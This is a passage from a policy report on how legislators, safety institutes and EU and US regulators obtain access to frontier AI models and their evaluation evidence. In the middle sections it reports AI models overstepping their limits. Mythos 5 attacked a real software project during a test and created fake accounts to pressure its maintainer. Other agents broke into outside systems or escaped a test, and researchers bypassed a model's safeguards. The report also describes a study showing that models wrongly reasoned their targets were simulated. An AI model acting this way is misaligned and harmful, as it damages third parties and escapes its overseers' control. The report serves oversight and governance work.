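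| Full publication after a fixed delay | A check on the evaluator's judgement | Too late for decisions about current models |
| A second evaluator who reads the full report | Another expert opinion | The developer may choose the second evaluator |
| Confidential disclosure to a public body | A check by someone who answers to the public | The body may leak, or be unable to explain its conclusions |

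METR's published ratios show the limits of the second option. Readers know how much faster Anthropic's benchmark score rose, but not which hidden evidence shaped METR's main estimate. Delay would suit methods that competitors are likely to discover soon anyway, but it would do little to help a committee that has to decide now whether to limit the speed of AI research.

Confidential disclosure suits the committee's request best. The committee could appoint two technical advisers with no ties to AI companies and let them read the full report in a secure room, without taking copies. They would answer a few questions agreed in advance: whether the hidden evidence supports METR's estimate, whether any of it strongly contradicts that estimate, and whether each redaction protects a real secret. A rival would learn very little from their answers, but the committee would no longer have to rely entirely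 on METR and Anthropic.

Private access wouldn't give the public the evidence Cotra wants it to have. The committee would know more, but voters would still have to take its advisers' word for the result. The advisers could reduce this problem by publishing their disagreements as well as their conclusions, so that readers could tell when the evidence was ambiguous.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena to the company would also protect METR, the evaluator, because it wouldn't have to choose between helping legislators and keeping Anthropic's trust.

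Evaluators could avoid some of these disputes by specifying in the contract which public bodies may read the unredacted report and under what conditions. The developer would then have to raise its objections before the work began, when the evaluator could still turn down the job.

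## When one government agency controls another's access to a model

Anthropic decided for itself what Byrne's committee could read. In other cases, a government controls the overseer's access to a developer's model. This is usually the US government, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. The overseers whose access it delays are US allies and sometimes its own agencies.

The simplest way for one agency to control another's access to a model is to test it first. Evaluators often have only days or weeks with a model before its release, so the first tester uses up time that the next one needs. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order promising a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the US government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. If a developer can't show the model to anyone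 else until that review ends, a foreign institute has only the remaining days before release to test it.

An agency can also classify its results. The White House planned to let intelligence agencies, among others, review new models, as Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*. If an agency classified its findings, civilian regulators and foreign institutes might still be unable to see them long after the model goes on sale.

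Export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners, are much blunter. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique.

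A government can also decide who may become a customer. *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, published by The Next Web, cites CNBC's sources as saying that organisations now need US government approval to join Anthropic's Project Glasswing or OpenAI's Daybreak, which give selected partners access to powerful models. The White House says participation is voluntary, which CNBC's sources dispute.

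Sometimes only one agency has an agreement with a developer. Every other agency then has to ask that agency for results or start its own negotiations with the developer.

### Britain and Mythos 5.1

UK AISI tested Anthropic's earlier Mythos models without any public dispute. In May 2026 it published results for a new version of Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Quartz (2026) reports that UK AISI and the US government both tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by attacking them before their release in June.

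Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic hadn't given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Unnamed people told the Financial Times that this had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Ruberry describes a fear in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

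Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use. UK AISI could therefore test Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but only with its filters in place. The institute would have learned much more about how well the underlying model can hack by testing Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters.

On 22 September, Anthropic released the model Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

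A senior US official gave Politico the reason, "because they're American companies," and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

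On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Some of these claims are much better established than others. De Zoete spoke under his own name about the missing access, and Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. The account of the White House request comes from unnamed officials, but they include one from each government, so it is hard to dismiss. The only source for the reversal is one newspaper's report.

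Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Politico wrote that the company appeared to have agreed to the request, and Anthropic declined to comment. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners, so Washington had some influence. But the request became public more than three weeks after the date on the system card. If the White House made the request only in late September, the request can't explain a decision Anthropic had made by the start of the month. The US official's description of a standing policy suggests that the request, or something like it, came earlier.

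It is also unclear how much the request affected the models released on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts them as the second case in a month of Anthropic declining to submit a model, but neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared.

It is also unclear whether testing of new models has resumed. The reported reversal lets developers share models with Britain, but they can still choose not to give UK AISI access. Anthropic mentions no government tester on its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which followed in November. This is weak evidence, because the page refers readers to a separate system card for safety results.

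UK AISI still had some access to Anthropic's models. It ran new experiments on Mythos 5 after an incident in July and published the results on 23 October. The dispute was about early access to the newest models, which matters most when a government wants to influence a release.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 just as the dispute over Mythos 5.1 was becoming public in Britain. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access and was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

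BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the negotiations lasted five months. That would mean they began around April, when Mythos Preview was Anthropic's newest Mythos model. ENISA received access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

Many companies had a Mythos model long before ENISA did. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms were using one through Project Glasswing in early June. By then, Anthropic had extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Its summary doesn't name the countries, so it isn't clear how many of them were EU organisations. After the June export controls, the US government let American organisations regain access first, and DW put their number at more than 100.

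The exception applied to organisations, not nationalities. Approved organisations could let their foreign staff use Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. For example, a French engineer at an approved American company could use the model, while a French company still had to wait.

The US government caused part of ENISA's delay, but it's hard to say how much. ENISA got access 93 days after Mythos 5 was released, and the export controls were in force for only 18 of those days. The government may also have contributed to the delay during the other 75, since Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to bring back its international partners. But ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is also American, so a general US policy of keeping models from Europeans can't be the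 whole explanation.

ENISA could use Mythos 5 to evaluate the model's hacking abilities and its defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). The EU also wants to strengthen its own security, as Gouin-Peyrot (2026) notes in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. But ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1, so it was testing a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

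Mythos 5 is about as useful to ENISA as the newer Mythos 5.1 for finding flaws in European systems. In Anthropic's own tests on open-source software, Mythos 5 found a vulnerability in 80.0% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%. But Mythos 5.1 was better at turning flaws into attacks. Given known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, against 221 for Mythos 5. If ENISA judged the danger by testing only Mythos 5, it would somewhat underestimate what an attacker could do with Mythos 5.1.

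Also, Regnier's announcement was about ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and not the AI Office, which regulates these models in the EU. A cybersecurity agency may learn whether a model can break into a hospital's network without examining whether it deceives users or helps people make weapons. Examining those risks would require another test or another agreement.

### Inside the US government

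The United States has no single agency that tests AI models and decides who else may see them. Several bodies have a say, and they get their influence in different ways.

| Body | What it did in 2026 | Source of its influence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Tested the original and revised safeguards on Fable 5 | Voluntary work with developers |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6; reportedly asked developers to make UK AISI wait | Requests from the White House |
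| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Joined the request about GPT-5.6 | Requests from the White House |
| Pentagon | Labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Government purchasing |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Used Mythos while the White House was still planning a review process | Its own use of the model |

In May 2026 the government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

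In June, Anthropic promised "designated government partners" earlier access to any model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also offered them staff, computing power and advance copies of its threat reports. Only designated agencies benefit from these promises, which Anthropic made as part of its work with the US government. It described the arrangement as a possible start to global coordination, but made no matching promise to allied institutes.

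Much of the government's influence doesn't depend on agreements. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before releasing it more widely. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI executives said at the time that the voluntary process promised in Trump's order didn't exist yet. The government had just forced a competitor's models offline, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to accept.

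Some US agencies also had trouble getting models, and in the clearest case their own government was responsible. Around March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, which effectively blacklisted the company. By the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans* reports that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

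The administration also considered requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Under that plan, a city government choosing a chatbot would have depended on military testers and would have needed to see their results, or at least to learn what they had tested for.

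In August the White House told companies that its review would cover only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Delays in reviewing these models are especially harmful to allies, because a foreign institute can't get a closed model before release without going through Washington, whereas anyone can download and test an open one. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) says it was unclear when, or whether, the White House would publish the details of the review. If allies don't know how long a US review should take, they can't tell an ordinary delay from a refusal.

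### Results that travel without the model

An overseer that can't get access to a model may still get another agency's findings about it. Publishing the findings is the most reliable way to share them, because nobody has to approve the recipients. UK AISI published its May results on Mythos Preview, so ENISA, CAISI and anyone else could read them.

The institute's work on its July incident was more useful to other testers. During a hacking evaluation, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but no harm resulted.

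In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An institute that has never used Mythos 5 could apply this advice to its own tests.

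The public learned much less about CAISI's findings on Fable 5. Anthropic's June post says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't give the number of attempts or the failure rate.

Anthropic published far more about a test of Fable 5.1 by a private contractor, Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours on it and sent more than 6,500 requests. The contractor reported 11 possible breaks, and in four sessions it obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Those details would be much more useful than two words of praise to a foreign institute judging how hard the testers had tried and where to look next.

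Even detailed test results can't replace access to the model, because they cover only the questions the first tester chose and a reader can't follow up on a strange reply. Results also go out of date quickly. In May, only a month after Mythos Preview's launch, UK AISI tested a version that outperformed earlier ones.

Much less is public about what institutes tell each other in private. These exchanges could carry more detail, including attacks that nobody should publish, but an agency can stop sharing without anyone outside noticing. The US government is also likely to hear about some failures first. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Anthropic has promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of serious jailbreaks. Neither the requirement nor the promise guarantees that the UK government or the EU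 will hear at the same time.

### What a national head start costs allies

The security case for reviewing models at home first is reasonable. A model that turns almost every crash it is given into a working exploit is dangerous to anyone whose software is out of date. If the US government gets the model first, it can look for vulnerabilities in American power grids and military networks and fix them before more people can use it. Each additional tester also increases the risk of leaks.

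UK AISI's July incident gives this argument some support, because the institute's test environment failed to contain the model. The institute says it has since improved its containment and monitoring. But the official quoted by Politico didn't mention the incident, and American organisations have had similar failures, including OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. If such incidents disqualified testers, the developers would have to stop testing too.

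The argument is also weaker when the flaws are in widely used software, because national review helps allies only if the reviewers share what they find. British and American hospitals run many of the same browsers and operating systems. If a US agency finds a flaw in one of them and quietly patches its own machines, it protects Americans but leaves allies exposed, at least until the software's maker publishes a fix.

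Security concerns don't justify delaying every kind of test. A worry about hacking might justify holding back a version with loose cyber filters, but not stopping another institute from checking whether the model lies to its users or evades its monitors. The White House request, however, reportedly covered new models as a whole.

Delay also has a drawback for the United States, because UK AISI's researchers may catch what CAISI misses. Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If each institute had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 9% of the time. The real benefit would be smaller because the two institutes probably miss some of the same flaws, but a second team with different tests is still worth having.

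The UK government was preparing to call for international AI regulation and tougher security as the reversal became public, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A country that has seen a foreign official cut off its safety institute's access to a model has good reason to want legal powers over companies that sell there, instead of relying on goodwill.

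A fixed-length head start for the US would keep most of the security benefit and do much less harm to allies' testing. Suppose developers share a model 30 days before release and the US has exclusive access for the first ten. An allied institute would still get 20 days, about three times as long as UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the US review has no deadline, the ally could get no time, even if nobody formally refuses it access. The June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which both governments tested beforehand, suggests that a shared schedule is practical.

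## Which body the law allows to ask, and through whom

UK AISI could lose early access to new models because it had that access only by agreement. A legal right to demand evidence is much harder to take away, but lawmakers rarely give that right to all the bodies that need the evidence. They usually choose one body to ask the developer and make the others go through that body.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on which bodies may request access and through whom. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of them from 27 July 2026, mostly by giving more control to the Commission's AI Office. Under the Act, an overseer's route to access depends on whether it is asking about general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, or the systems that companies build on them, such as a tool that ranks job applicants.

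### Evidence about a model

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it request the documentation developers must keep under the Act, and any other information it needs to check their compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the information wanted, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

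If the documents don't settle the matter, or if the AI Office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, Article 92 lets it test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the European Commission can order a developer to open up, including an API, the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must meet a deadline and can't impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation, so the Commission could object to the rate limits that ordinary customers face.

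The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This would keep the test questions private, but the developer's own staff would switch off the logging, so the Commission would still need some way to check that they had.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR could not rely on such a penalty at Anthropic.

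The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, for example, would have many such ties to declare. Contracts with developers don't automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission will probably often have to choose between evaluators who know the most advanced models well and evaluators with no ties to the companies that make them.

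The Act also set up a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. The panel can't ask a developer for anything itself. Under the wording quoted in DATUREX's *Art. 91 AI Act*, it must send the Commission a "duly substantiated request". If the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work, the Commission may then ask the developer for it, but doesn't have to. Panel members can also gain access if the Commission appoints them as experts for an evaluation, which it can do without an open call.

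### Evidence about a system

Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check whether products on sale follow the law. When an authority investigates a high-risk AI system, it can request the system's documentation and its training and test data directly from the company that provides it.

The authority can also get the source code, but only under two conditions in Article 74, which the Omnibus did not change. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the authority must already have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Anyone studying a tool built on a large model loses little from these limits, because the code shows how the tool feeds an application to the model and what it does with the answer, while most of the behaviour comes from the weights.

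The authority has more difficulty getting information about the underlying model. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, describes cases where an authority can't finish its investigation because it can't get this information. Under Article 75, the authority makes every appropriate effort to get the information itself, then sends a reasoned request to the AI Office. The AI Office must reply within 30 days but supplies only what it considers relevant.

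The Omnibus took oversight of some systems away from national authorities. The AI Office now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer, and of any AI system that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category that has included ChatGPT since August. Exceptions apply for regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banks and courts.

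A national authority that suspects one of these systems of breaking the rules must write to the AI Office through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act. If it acts, it reports the main developments to the contact point, without confidential information.

In exchange, the AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with sales of €36.5 billion a year, that would be up to €5 million a day. But the premises must be in the EU, so an inspector in Dublin may find sales staff and lawyers while the training records and the people who understand them are in San Francisco.

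The Omnibus also changed how fundamental rights bodies, such as equality regulators, get documents about high-risk systems. The original Article 77, quoted in *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2024), let them demand the documents and required them only to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the EU AI Act's current *Article 77*, they must ask that authority, which passes on the documents it has or gets them from the company.

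| Who wants the evidence | What it can get | Whom it must ask | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Model documents, access to the model | The developer | Set in each request |
| Scientific panel | Information needed for its own tasks | The Commission, which may decline | None |
| Market surveillance authority | Documents and data on a high-risk system | The system's provider | Set by the authority |
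| Market surveillance authority | Information about the underlying model | The AI Office | 30 days |
| Market surveillance authority | Action on a system in the AI Office's sole charge | The AI Office, through the national contact point | Four months for a decision on whether to act |
| Fundamental rights body | Information and documents under the Act | The market surveillance authority | "Without undue delay" |

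Researchers, journalists and national parliaments have no comparable right under these articles.

### A complaint about a hiring tool

Suppose a national equality body hears that a hiring tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names. A software firm sells the tool and built it on another company's general-purpose model. The equality body wants the firm's bias tests and whatever the model's developer knows about how the model treats names. Its request would go through these steps:

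1. The equality body asks the market surveillance authority.
2. The authority checks its own files, then asks the software firm or the employer that uses the tool.
3. The firm has its own tests but not the developer's. The authority tries to get those and fails, so it sends a reasoned request to the AI Office.
4. The AI Office gets the material from the developer and passes on what it considers relevant.
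5. The authority gives the evidence to the equality body, which must keep it confidential.

The equality body therefore has to go through two other public bodies to reach the developer. The second, the AI Office, has to judge what is relevant to whether the tool breaks the AI Act, while the equality body wants to know whether it breaks discrimination law. A test showing that the model treats French and Algerian names differently bears on both questions, but an internal email about which groups the developer decided not to test might look irrelevant to an official checking technical requirements.

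If the model's developer also sells the hiring tool, the AI Office has sole charge of the tool and, according to the Omnibus's preamble, the same role as a market surveillance authority. The equality body would then presumably ask the AI Office directly, which removes one intermediary. If the equality body instead persuades its national authority to request an investigation, that request goes through the contact point, and a decision on it could take four months. Even if the request is accepted, the updates sent back can't include the confidential evidence.

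At present neither route would yield much. The Omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk hiring systems, including the duty to keep technical documentation, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A tool that goes on sale before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, the firm can keep selling copies of the same tool under the same exemption. An equality body could therefore ask in 2029 for documents that the firm never had to write.

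According to the Omnibus's preamble, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. So if national discrimination law lets the equality body demand an employer's records, it doesn't need the AI Act to get them. If documents aren't enough to show whether a high-risk system has broken fundamental rights law, Article 77 lets the body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

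A test would probably be more useful than the developer's files. The authority could submit thousands of identical applications under different names and compare the scores. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries help more than deeper access for this kind of comparison. The developer's files would matter more if the test showed a gap and the equality body wanted to know who knew about it.

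The amended Article 77 covers any information or documents held under the Act, while the old version covered only documents about certain high-risk systems. The authority must also obtain what it doesn't already have. An equality body with no technical staff may do better under the new rule, but one that has such staff and knows exactly what to ask for has lost a direct route to the documents.

### What the AI Office has asked for so far

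The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's published guidance. The Commission says it may use formal powers if these aren't sufficient.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, adds that developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 developers had received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some of the requests concerned safety, while others concerned copyright and transparency and went mainly to companies that had stayed out of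 the voluntary talks or hadn't published summaries of their training data.

The AI Office titled these letters "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer into thinking a reply is optional. Under the Omnibus, a company needn't answer a "simple request" from the AI Office about a system that the Office alone supervises, although any answer it gives must be accurate. But Article 91, which covers models, requires the developer to supply the information. If the letters rest on Article 91, as TIC's en la Web reports, a developer that ignored one would risk a fine.

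Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems and after the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It isn't clear whether these requests were the August letters or a second round.

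The AI Office can reject an answer like the one OpenAI gave Representative Casar and demand a better one. But some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. A developer could argue that an agent that escaped from an internal test was running on such a model, so the AI Office had no right to ask about it.

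On 11 September, Commission spokesman Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But every reported use of the new powers has been a request for information. The Commission has not announced an order for access to a model under Article 92 yet, so nobody knows how well the rules on weights and logging will work against a reluctant developer.

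### What the Code of Practice offers evaluators

The Act gives outside evaluators no legal right of access, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes some provision for them. The Commission published the Code in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer should have qualified independent evaluators test one of the most powerful models before releasing it, and give them enough access, information and time to do so. After release, it should give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards, which is well beyond what the ordinary API offers. The developer shouldn't train on the evaluators' test questions without permission, or sue them for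 good-faith testing.

The developer still makes most decisions. It chooses the evaluators, though it should publish its criteria, and it judges how much access and time are enough. It can provide access through an API or on its own premises. It can also skip the outside tests before release if it considers the new model at least as safe as an earlier one that went through a full assessment, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

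The exemption for safe models is reasonable in principle, because testing every minor update would waste the time of the few people able to do it. But the developer makes the comparison itself, so if the comparison is wrong, outside testers may never see the model and find the error. The AI Office can question the decision afterwards. An evaluator the developer turned down can complain to the AI Office but can't demand access.

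### American laws that send reports to one office

Under the main American state laws, officials receive reports about models but don't get access to them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It is also one of the few laws that cover models not released to the public, because it requires these developers to regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

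The Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Public records law doesn't apply to the reports, so a journalist can't request them. Outside evaluators and researchers don't receive them either. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out the names. A state legislator asking about one company's incident would therefore depend on the office agreeing to share the report.

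SB 53 is better on what developers publish. A developer that redacts its public safety documents must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. California's attorney general can sue over violations, and the full version would then be available as evidence.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department has long examined banks, whose secrets it has to keep, but the law doesn't give outside researchers a way to use what the department learns.

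The main federal proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would go further than either state law. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private verification organisations to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifiers would examine a company's safety framework, its governance and how it monitors and reduces risks. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

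The Under Secretary would receive the verifiers' reports. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports too, so they wouldn't have to wait for the federal government to act. The bill also provides for federal standards on how developers justify redactions. It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

A separate Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

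Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Politico published the confidential text in October 2026 and that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

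Dropping the licence would make it easier for small evaluators and university teams to take part, but no public body would check in advance whether an evaluator was competent and independent of the company. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If a federal law replaced SB 53's reporting rules without naming another recipient, California would lose reports it gets today.

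### Britain has expertise but no power to ask

The UK has no statute of this kind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access, and others include the lack of independent checks on safety claims and of mandatory incident reporting. The committee praises UK AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee faced the same problem nine days later, when it asked Anthropic for METR's full report.

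The government has preferred to regulate AI where people use it. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models. The minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on models being tested. So Parliament couldn't easily find out from the government what the voluntary system was producing. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to UK AISI that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

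Regulating AI at the point of use works reasonably well for a hiring tool, because the employer is in Britain and an existing regulator can question it. It works badly for a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because the developer holds the evidence and has no British regulator. The committee notes that most developers are in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British access law would therefore need a sanction that reached them, such as a ban on UK sales, and a developer might leave a market of that size rather than hand over its weights.

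The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that Britain has many regulators responsible for some AI harms but no single body to coordinate them, which leaves gaps where people can't get redress.

### One contact or several

A single point of contact has practical advantages. Few public bodies can interpret a model's internals or spot what is missing from a training record, so it makes sense to put people with these skills in one office. A developer can also answer one detailed request instead of 27 overlapping ones, which leaves its engineers more time to fix problems.

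Security may matter most. If each office that held a secret document had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, giving a copy to one office in each of the EU's 27 countries, instead of to a single office, would raise the chance of at least one leak from 2% to about 42%, assuming the leaks were unrelated.

The drawback is that every other overseer then depends on one office's workload, priorities and nerve. If the AI Office is busy with hacking agents, a complaint about a hiring tool may wait. A foreign government that wanted to slow European oversight would need to pressure only one office, just as the White House needed to approach only two companies to interrupt UK AISI's testing.

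Each intermediary can also fail to pass on evidence through honest misjudgement. Suppose a market surveillance authority and the AI Office each recognise and pass on an important document 80% of the time. The equality body would then get it 64% of the time. If the body could also ask the developer directly, and that worked half the time, its chance of getting the document would rise to 82%.

Confidentiality rules can block the use of evidence even within a single institution. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, but according to the Omnibus's preamble, it may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. An official investigating ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act might therefore need OpenAI's permission to use what a colleague had learned about it under the AI Act.

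The case for a single contact is much stronger for weights and training methods than for records of how a system treated particular people. Weights and training methods are valuable to thieves and hard to interpret, so one expert office should hold them, and it should have to give reasons when it refuses another public body's request. The Omnibus already has a version of this rule for national authorities, but four months is too long to wait for a refusal. Records of how people were treated are less dangerous to share and easier to understand. For example, an employer could send last year's scores for job applicants directly to an equality body, which wouldn't need the developer's secrets.

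## Evidence on auditors chosen, paid or supplied by the company they audit

The FRONTIER Act and the EU's Code of Practice both rely on private evaluators to check AI developers, and under the Code the developer picks them. Other industries have used similar auditors for decades, and researchers have measured how well they work, most convincingly in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

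### Four kinds of dependence

A company can choose its auditor, pay it, supply the evidence and end the relationship. An auditor without one of these ties may still have the others. For example, Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but it can stop inviting METR back.

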